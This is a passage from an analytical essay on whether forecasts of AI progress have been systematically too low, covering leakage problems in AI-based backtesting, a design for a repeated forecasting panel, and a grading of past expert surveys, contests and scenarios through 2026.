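Capital spending by the largest data centre companies is a real case of a third surge. Analysts' consensus forecasts were too low by 0.27 in 2024 and 0.36 in 2025, measured as log ratios. Raising the 2026 consensus of $527 billion by the average of those two errors, on the log scale, would have given a forecast of about $722 billion. Judged by later estimates of 2026 spending, this correction would have reduced the error from about +0.4 to between +0.04 and +0.10, so most of the third error was predictable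 from the first two.

The same rule would have failed for hardware prices. The 40% growth trend in chip performance per dollar had an average error of +0.09 over 2024 and 2025. Anyone correcting for that error would have expected even cheaper computation in 2026, but rents for AI chips rose that year. Both cases are also easy to pick out in hindsight, so evaluators need to choose the rule in advance.

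### Re-running old questions with AI

Forecasters had other information besides past errors. An AI system with no information from after a certain date could, in principle, show what a capable forecaster would have predicted from all of it. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, companies that build AI forecasters already give them snapshots of old data and test them repeatedly on past questions to see which methods work best.

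To study bias, an evaluator could give such a system the questions from an old survey and divide the experts' error into two parts:

outcome − experts' forecast = (outcome − AI's forecast) + (AI's forecast − experts' forecast)

Suppose experts in 2022 forecast a score of 50%, the actual score was 70%, and an AI limited to information from 2022 forecasts 62%. The experts could then have avoided 12 points of their 20-point error, but the AI's forecast is still 8 points too low.

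This works only if the AI has no information about what happened later. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for such tests, sets two conditions, both hard to meet. The model's training data must end by the forecast date, and any search tool must return only information that was available then.

Search engines let users exclude pages from after a given date, but *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that this filter often fails. For 71% of the 393 old Metaculus questions tested, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. Some websites had updated old articles, while others displayed links to recent news beside them. On 93 questions whose answers had leaked, an AI model had a Brier score of 0.24 with clean pages, hardly better than always answering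 50%. With pages that contained strong leaks, its score improved to 0.11.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the models had followed the instruction, they should have done about equally well on questions settled before and after their training data ended. The instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between the two sets of questions. The remaining gap was larger for models trained to reason at length, even though their written reasoning almost never mentioned anything after the cutoff.

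Leaked knowledge would spoil a test for bias in a particular way, by making shocks look like mistakes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w) × P(honest) + w × Y

where P(honest) is the forecast the model would have made without the leak, Y is the outcome, and w is between 0 and 1. In the example, suppose an honest AI would have forecast 50%, the same as the experts. If w is 0.5, it forecasts 60% instead, and the evaluator concludes that the experts could have avoided half of an error that was entirely a shock. Its squared error falls by three-quarters, from 400 to 100, so a partial leak is enough to make the AI look far better than the experts.

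Zhang and Stadie also show that leaks improve scores most when the outcome surprised people and the training data covered it well. Both conditions are true of the best-known recent AI milestones.

A common way to look for leaks is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, where a leak was impossible, and four still seemed to have one. This happened because the models had more information about the months close to the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie recommend a better check, which is to compare the model with a second one that has an earlier cutoff and whose accuracy without leaks declines over time in the same way.

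The choice of questions can leak information too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that people who write questions today as if from an earlier date tend to choose subjects that turned out to matter. Evaluators can avoid this by reusing the questions from old AI surveys word for word, including those about developments that never happened.

The cleanest solution is a model trained only on text from before the cutoff. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a family of such models in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* and describe their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what was predictable. The bound may be very low, because these models are small. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the largest model in the families with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024 has 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns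 in training), far fewer than leading models have. Even if such a model also misses a surge in AI progress, a better forecaster might have predicted it.

Even a strong model without leaks may share the experts' bias, since it learned from what people like them wrote, so its agreement with the experts doesn't show that they were unbiased. Marginal Revolution's *What do LLMs expect for the economy?* (2023) describes a study in which a language model forecast the economy from Wall Street Journal articles. Its forecasts under-reacted to news, much as professional forecasters' do.

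For future forecasts, organisers can avoid most of these problems by saving a strong open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and a snapshot of relevant web pages on the day of each survey. They could then re-run the questions years later without information from after the survey leaking into the answers.

### A design for a repeated panel

LEAP already has some of what such a test requires. It is a three-year survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and it collects quartiles as well as medians. But most of its questions are new each time. The institute says its eighth survey, in spring 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the first survey, so there are still hardly any revisions to study.

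To test for bias, a panel's organisers could ask the same core questions every six months, and these should cover several areas that different shocks affect, such as coding, mathematics, robotics and scientific research. For each area, panelists would forecast the result six months ahead, which gives errors that don't overlap, and the result on one fixed later date, which gives revisions. The organisers should prefer measures without a ceiling and say in advance what will replace any benchmark that gets close to 100%.

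The panelists should also forecast the main inputs on the same dates, including spending by named companies, the rental price of a named chip, and the computation used in the largest training run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier LEAP survey that asked about data centre construction and company valuations, so this would not be a large change. Organisers would have to repeat these questions as regularly as the ones about AI progress.

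Before the first outcome, the organisers would publish their correction rule. A simple one is

corrected forecast = forecast + [n / (n + 4)] × ē

where ē is the average of the n errors known so far, on whatever scale suits the question. The fraction comes from the earlier Bayesian estimate with a prior standard deviation of half a typical shock. It adds a third of the average error after two periods, half after four and three-quarters after 12. If panelists see their average error, they may start correcting for it themselves, and the rule would then count the bias twice. Organisers could show it to a randomly chosen half of the panel and apply the rule only to the other half. This would also reveal whether feedback alone removes the bias.

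It takes much longer to show that a correction improves forecasts than to detect the bias. Suppose the evaluator somehow knows the bias b exactly and adds it to every forecast. The squared error then falls by

e² − (e − b)² = 2be − b²

This has a mean of b² and a standard deviation of 2bσ. The mean is b/(2σ) standard deviations above zero, half the b/σ for the errors themselves, so the evaluator needs four times as many periods. The table gives the number of independent periods needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

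| True bias, in shock standard deviations | To detect the bias | To show that correcting it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 125 |

If the panel covers four areas and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, each half-year provides about 1.6 independent observations. Detecting a bias of half a typical shock would then take nearly ten years. Recording the expected inputs could shorten this by letting evaluators remove input surprises from the errors. If that halves the errors' standard deviation, as in the earlier example, the same bias equals one standard deviation, and the panel could detect it in about two and a half years. It would still need nearly ten years to show that the correction improves its forecasts. These figures hold only if one half-year's surprises don't continue into the next and evaluators know how strongly progress responds to inputs, so a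 real panel would need longer.

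## What the record of AI forecasts shows under these tests

No AI survey has run long enough for a test that strict. But researchers have collected AI forecasts in surveys, contests and published scenarios since 2016, and enough outcomes are now known to apply the simpler tests.

### The surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. Scott Alexander graded the median dates in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six that were too early and six that were too late, and judged the experts about right.

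That balance depends on which milestones he counted. All six that came early had a median date of 2026, so they weren't due yet. Nine others with the same date hadn't arrived, and nobody could know in 2023 whether they would be late. Lehmann's rule of scoring only what is due leaves nine milestones with median dates up to the end of 2022. AI reached one on time (winning at poker) and three within about a year after their dates, and the other five were still outstanding. If the medians had been right and the milestones independent, the chance of so few being on time would have been only 2%. On this scoring, the experts of 2016 expected too much progress. However, three of the five outstanding milestones are video games, so their delays may share a cause, such as researchers losing interest in games.

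The results could look quite different if graded at the end of 2026. AI had reached six of the 15 milestones forecast for 2026 by the time Alexander wrote, so two more would put that group ahead of schedule. The most distant forecast already looks far too slow, because the median expert did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal until 2066.

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time Alexander counted nine milestones that came early and none that came late. But the earliest median date in the new answers was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when he wrote.

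The nine early arrivals also have few separate causes. Three had happened before the survey, including an AI's victory over poker champions in 2019. Five more came from ChatGPT alone, which OpenAI released three months after the survey ended. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which experts gave them a 10% chance of happening. If those dates had been right, we would expect at most about three of the 32 milestones to arrive that early. Eight or more would do so about 1% of the time if the milestones were independent. Counting ChatGPT as one event removes most of that significance, because even unbiased forecasters will sometimes see an event happen that they gave less than a 10% chance.

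The three milestones that had already happened are better evidence of bias. No later shock can explain why experts in 2022 forecast 2027 for something an AI did in 2019. Some respondents may have assumed the question meant something harder. Alexander doubts this, because the experts also expected to wait four to ten years for the five milestones that ChatGPT was about to reach.

He suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical median date moved three years later. Some of that movement may be correct, because if a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year, its median date should move one year later for every year it fails to arrive. But people who always answer "about five years" will predict dates that are too late on nearly every question once progress speeds up.

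AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a third round of the survey, which put almost the same questions to 2,778 researchers in October 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 48 years earlier. These changes are revisions rather than forecast errors. Both followed the release of ChatGPT, so they are probably one response to the same news. Their size depends partly on how the answers are analysed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

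### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The results for June 2022 were as follows.

| | Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.45 |
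| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |
| Average | | | +11.6 | +0.58 |
| t | | | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The famous miss on MATH depended on the timing of one result, which shows how little one contest can establish about bias. A system called Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been 6 points too high and the average error across the four benchmarks would have been less than +1. That doesn't make the forecast a good one, since people who thought such a jump possible in the following days should have given it some weight.

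The second year was more informative, because forecasters had seen the first miss. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt grades his July 2022 forecasts for June 2023. The outcome was 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. His median was therefore slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU, as an unbiased forecaster's might be. The Metaculus crowd did about as well.

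Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt to make their forecasts. They did fairly well on MATH, but in July their median for MMLU was 72.5%, about 14 points too low. Their MMLU error in logits was twice as large as in the first year. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%, so part of this error was avoidable.

OpenAI's GPT-4 produced the score that settled the MMLU question. The score surprised the crowd, but a few insiders already knew it. One contestant later wrote that they had skipped the question because they had known GPT-4's result months before the public did.

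Minerva also complicates the comparison between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the score on MATH would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt notes that they had failed to predict Minerva, and that the AI experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, but these still seemed too cautious to him.

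### What the LEAP panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel started in mid-2025, so few of its questions have reached their deadlines. But several forecasts have already proved too low, because the best score on a benchmark cannot fall back once it has passed the forecast.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more than 60 points too low, and most of the panel was further off. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%, a log error of +0.35.

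The forecasting error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, is harder to attribute to a later shock. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A surge of money or a fall in chip prices could not have changed the result so quickly. The experts had misjudged what developers could already do, although outsiders may have had no way of knowing this.

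The size of this miss is uncertain because the score came from only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A system that solves five of 15 might solve between about 15% and 58% of a much larger set of similar problems.

### The mathematics results of 2026

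The largest error in the record is in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem was about 2054. The example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's AI, Claude. Inc. Russia reports that an MIT specialist had finished checking the proof by 27 November.

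The researchers expected to wait about 17 times as long as they did. But 2054 is only a median, so a fair test depends on the chance they gave to the first two years. If they thought a solution equally likely in every year, that median implies a chance of about 4% by September 2026.

Other forecasters were not much closer. In August and September 2025, 277 experts forecast when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Murphy and colleagues report that the experts gave a 60% chance by 2040, or about 6% in the first year at a constant yearly rate. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The median forecast from 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but that question requires an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

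These forecasts all missed the same event, so they count as one surprise with a chance of about one in 20. Multiplying their probabilities (4%, 6% and 7%) would wrongly make the result look almost impossible. A survey with dozens of milestones should contain one or two surprises of that size, and those are the ones people write about afterwards.

The other mathematical results of 2026 also don't count as many separate surprises, because they came within months of one another from a few closely related models. In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and in July Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. These results do rule out that the Navier–Stokes result was a fluke.

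AI is still far from solving everything mathematicians give it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports on 49 unsolved problems from Epoch AI's FrontierMath project. By autumn 2026, AI had solved five alone and another five with people.

### Forecasts that were too fast or about right

*AI 2027* predicted more progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast.

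The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimated pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's, which put reality two to five months behind the scenario after 16 months. The rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the update also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been slow. A shortfall of a few months is also weak evidence of excessive optimism, because the scenario describes a most likely path, not a median.

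Company leaders erred in the same direction. Todd estimates that what they said would happen within six months took six to 18 months, a log error between 0 and −1.1. The anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had resolved five prominent predictions by September 2026, four of them as wrong. Three of those four were company leaders' forecasts for 2025: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce, and Elon Musk of xAI on AI smarter than any human. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Leaders also have reasons to sound bold, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that some of their grandest claims are partly marketing.

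These errors matter for judging the experts because leaders and experts faced the same shocks. If lucky shocks explain why the experts' forecasts were too low, the leaders' forecasts would have been much too high without that luck. If the shocks were small, the leaders were nearly right and the experts were biased. The outcomes fell between the two groups' forecasts, which is consistent with both explanations.

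Benchmarks may also exaggerate how fast AI is improving at ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks AI could complete there with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. An expert whose benchmark forecasts were too low might have been right, or even too optimistic, about real work.

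Forecasts about the economy have held up well so far. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd says there have been none. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid AI improvement have been right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

Forecasting little change is an easy way to be right for a few years, so this is weak evidence of skill. Forecasters expected AI to be less capable than it became but got the economy about right, so many probably overestimated how quickly a given level of capability affects growth and jobs. These two errors may have cancelled, as in the American energy projections, which suggests that their economic forecasts would have been wrong if they had known how capable AI would become.

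### Counting surprises instead of forecasts

The table below groups the forecasts by when their outcomes occurred. A plus sign means progress was faster than forecast. Three surges separate the groups: language models improved suddenly around the time of Minerva and ChatGPT, a faster trend began after 2024, and METR's estimates suggest a further acceleration from October 2025.

| Outcomes arrived | Forecast made | Forecasters and subject | Sign |
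|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2022 | 2016 | AI researchers: milestones due by 2022 | − |
| Mid-2022 to 2024 | August 2021 | Hypermind: MATH, MMLU and videos | + |
| | August 2021 | Hypermind: altered images | − |
| | Summer 2022 | AI researchers: milestones reached after the survey | + |
| | July 2022 | Steinhardt: MATH and MMLU | about 0 |
| | July 2022 | Hypermind: MMLU | + |
| | October 2022 | 2022 tournament: three benchmarks | + |
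| | by 2023 | Metaculus: benchmark scores | + |
| | by 2023 | Metaculus: computing power and numbers of papers | − |
| 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey: four benchmarks | mixed |
| | April 2025 | *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified | − |
| | by 2025 | Company leaders: abilities in 2025 | − |
| | 2025 | LEAP: share of work tasks assisted by AI | + |
| Since late 2025 | December 2024 | AI researchers: major mathematics problem | + |
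| | April 2025 | *AI 2027*: overall pace | − |
| | August 2025 | Todd: FrontierMath | + |
| | August–September 2025 | LEAP: Millennium problem | + |
| | November–December 2025 | LEAP: LiveCodeBench Pro | + |
| | January 2026 | Cotra: METR's 50% time horizon | + |
| | 2025 | Most forecasters: growth and employment | about 0 |

In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra writes that her forecast, the 24-hour median used earlier, looked clearly too conservative by early March.

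Of the 20 rows, 11 have a plus sign, six have a minus sign and three have neither. Because the question is whether experts underestimate what AI can do, it makes sense to leave out company leaders, the *AI 2027* scenario and the rows about inputs, use of AI and the economy. Of the 12 signed rows that remain, ten have a plus sign. If these rows were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 4% of the time, which looks like significant evidence of bias.

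That significance disappears when the 12 rows and the AI Digest survey are grouped into four periods. The sign is negative before mid-2022, positive from mid-2022 until 2024, weakly positive in 2025 (based on the AI Digest survey), and positive since then. At least three of four periods would share a sign 63% of the time by chance.

Four periods may be too many to count. The forecasts from 2024 and mid-2025 that failed in 2026 span two of the surges, so their errors include surprises from both. Someone could also drop the first period, because progress was different before large language models, and count three positive periods out of three. Three periods would all have the same sign by chance one time in four. Anyone who sets the boundaries or leaves a period out already knows the results, so none of these probabilities deserves much weight. The record is too short for a sign test to detect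 anything but a very large bias.

### Whether forecasters learned

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 came after the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so it should show whether the panel adjusted.

The panelists raised their expectations. In the first survey and again nine months later, they forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

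On two other questions in the same survey, the superforecasters predicted faster progress than the experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. They also expected artificial general intelligence in 2047, three years earlier than the experts did. In late 2025, the experts had still tended to forecast more progress where the two groups disagreed. The superforecasters' extra caution may therefore have been a habit that they corrected once the evidence was strong enough.

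The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon looks at first like another underprediction. The median expert expected the horizon to reach 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. The horizon had nearly reached the forecast level less than three weeks into a forecast period of more than eight months.

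Much of this error may come from the organisers' starting figure of 1.5 hours. Todd says AI had already passed three hours in April, so the 1.5-hour figure was probably out of date by the time the survey opened or soon after. The experts expected the horizon to grow by a factor of about 2.3. The same growth from 3.1 hours would give 7 hours, which is more than the 6 hours that Todd predicted and considered on track in October. The AI Digest survey had a similar problem with Cybench and revenue. An outdated starting figure can make a panel seem biased even if the panel judges the rate of progress correctly.

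Individual forecasters have also missed in both directions. Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark in 2025 and then underestimated the time horizon in 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for advanced AI moved later during 2025 and slightly earlier in the first half of 2026. This pattern looks more like forecasters learning from one year's results and then being surprised by the next than like a fixed habit of expecting too little. However, people who publish and grade their own forecasts are probably better at learning than most.

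### The faster trend after 2024

Todd says forecasts in early 2025 were low because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

If that is right, the errors were reasonable and amount to a single surprise. Suppose the old trend gives one unit of progress a year and the new trend gives two, and a forecaster thinks each equally likely. The best forecast is 1.5 units a year. After two years, it is too low by one unit if the faster trend lasts and too high by one unit if it doesn't. The same trend affects every benchmark, so the errors on 20 questions about 2026 all run in the same direction and count as one observation.

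The trend was hard to judge on FrontierMath, for example, because the best score jumped when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%.

| Starting point for measuring progress in 2025 | Rise during 2025 (logits) | Score at the end of 2026 if the rise repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 3.5 | 96% |
| 24%, after o3 | 0.8 | 60% |

The actual score was 94% by September. An extrapolation of the same benchmark could therefore have been almost exactly right or more than 30 points too low, depending on whether it started a few weeks earlier or later.

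The explanation doesn't cover all of Todd's errors. Measured from o3's 24%, the forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 allowed for a rise of only 0.4 logits in two years, which is slower than the rate in either row of the table. Todd also admits to treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when in logits it is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. That mistake was avoidable with the information available at the time, so it is a bias rather than bad luck, and it lowers the forecast for every benchmark that starts near zero.

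If uncertainty about the trend was the main problem, errors should have shrunk as the evidence built up. Todd claims to have corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and to have forecast more accurately since. The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, made at the same time, was still far too low. This is only one question with 15 problems, but it suggests that many experts took longer than Todd to accept the faster trend, or that they also made the error of scale.

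### Findings that don't depend on repeated counting

Grouping weakens the most impressive-sounding claims. The nine early milestones in the 2022 survey are mainly ChatGPT and things that had already happened. The 2026 mathematics results count as one surprise, however many groups of forecasters missed them. Todd is right that experts, superforecasters and the public all predicted progress that was too slow, but they answered questions about the same 18 months, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm a bias.

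Other findings hold up better because a common shock can't produce them. Forecasters have underestimated some things while overestimating others in the same period. The 2021 contestants predicted too little progress in mathematics and too much in resistance to altered images. Forecasts on the Metaculus questions that Open Philanthropy studied were too low for benchmarks but too high for inputs and, to a lesser extent, for economic indicators. Any tendency to underestimate progress is therefore specific to certain subjects, above all mathematics and language. Mathematics forecasts were much too low in 2022 and 2026 but about right in 2025. Two large surprises four years apart justify raising the next mathematics forecast somewhat, but they don't justify raising a forecast about robots.

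The finding that superforecasters were more cautious than AI experts also holds up under these tests, since both groups faced the same shocks. The gap appeared in the 2022 tournament and again in Todd's scoring, though the 2026 survey suggests it has largely disappeared.

The best evidence of bias in the record is a handful of errors that later events can't explain, because the information that would have improved each forecast was available when it was made. Researchers in 2022 gave future dates for milestones AI had already reached, Hypermind's forecasters predicted MMLU scores below what existing methods could probably achieve, and Todd extrapolated on the wrong scale. These errors all led forecasters to expect too little progress, but people noticed them because they were looking for reasons forecasts had been too low. Nobody has searched as hard for avoidable errors in forecasts that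 were too high.
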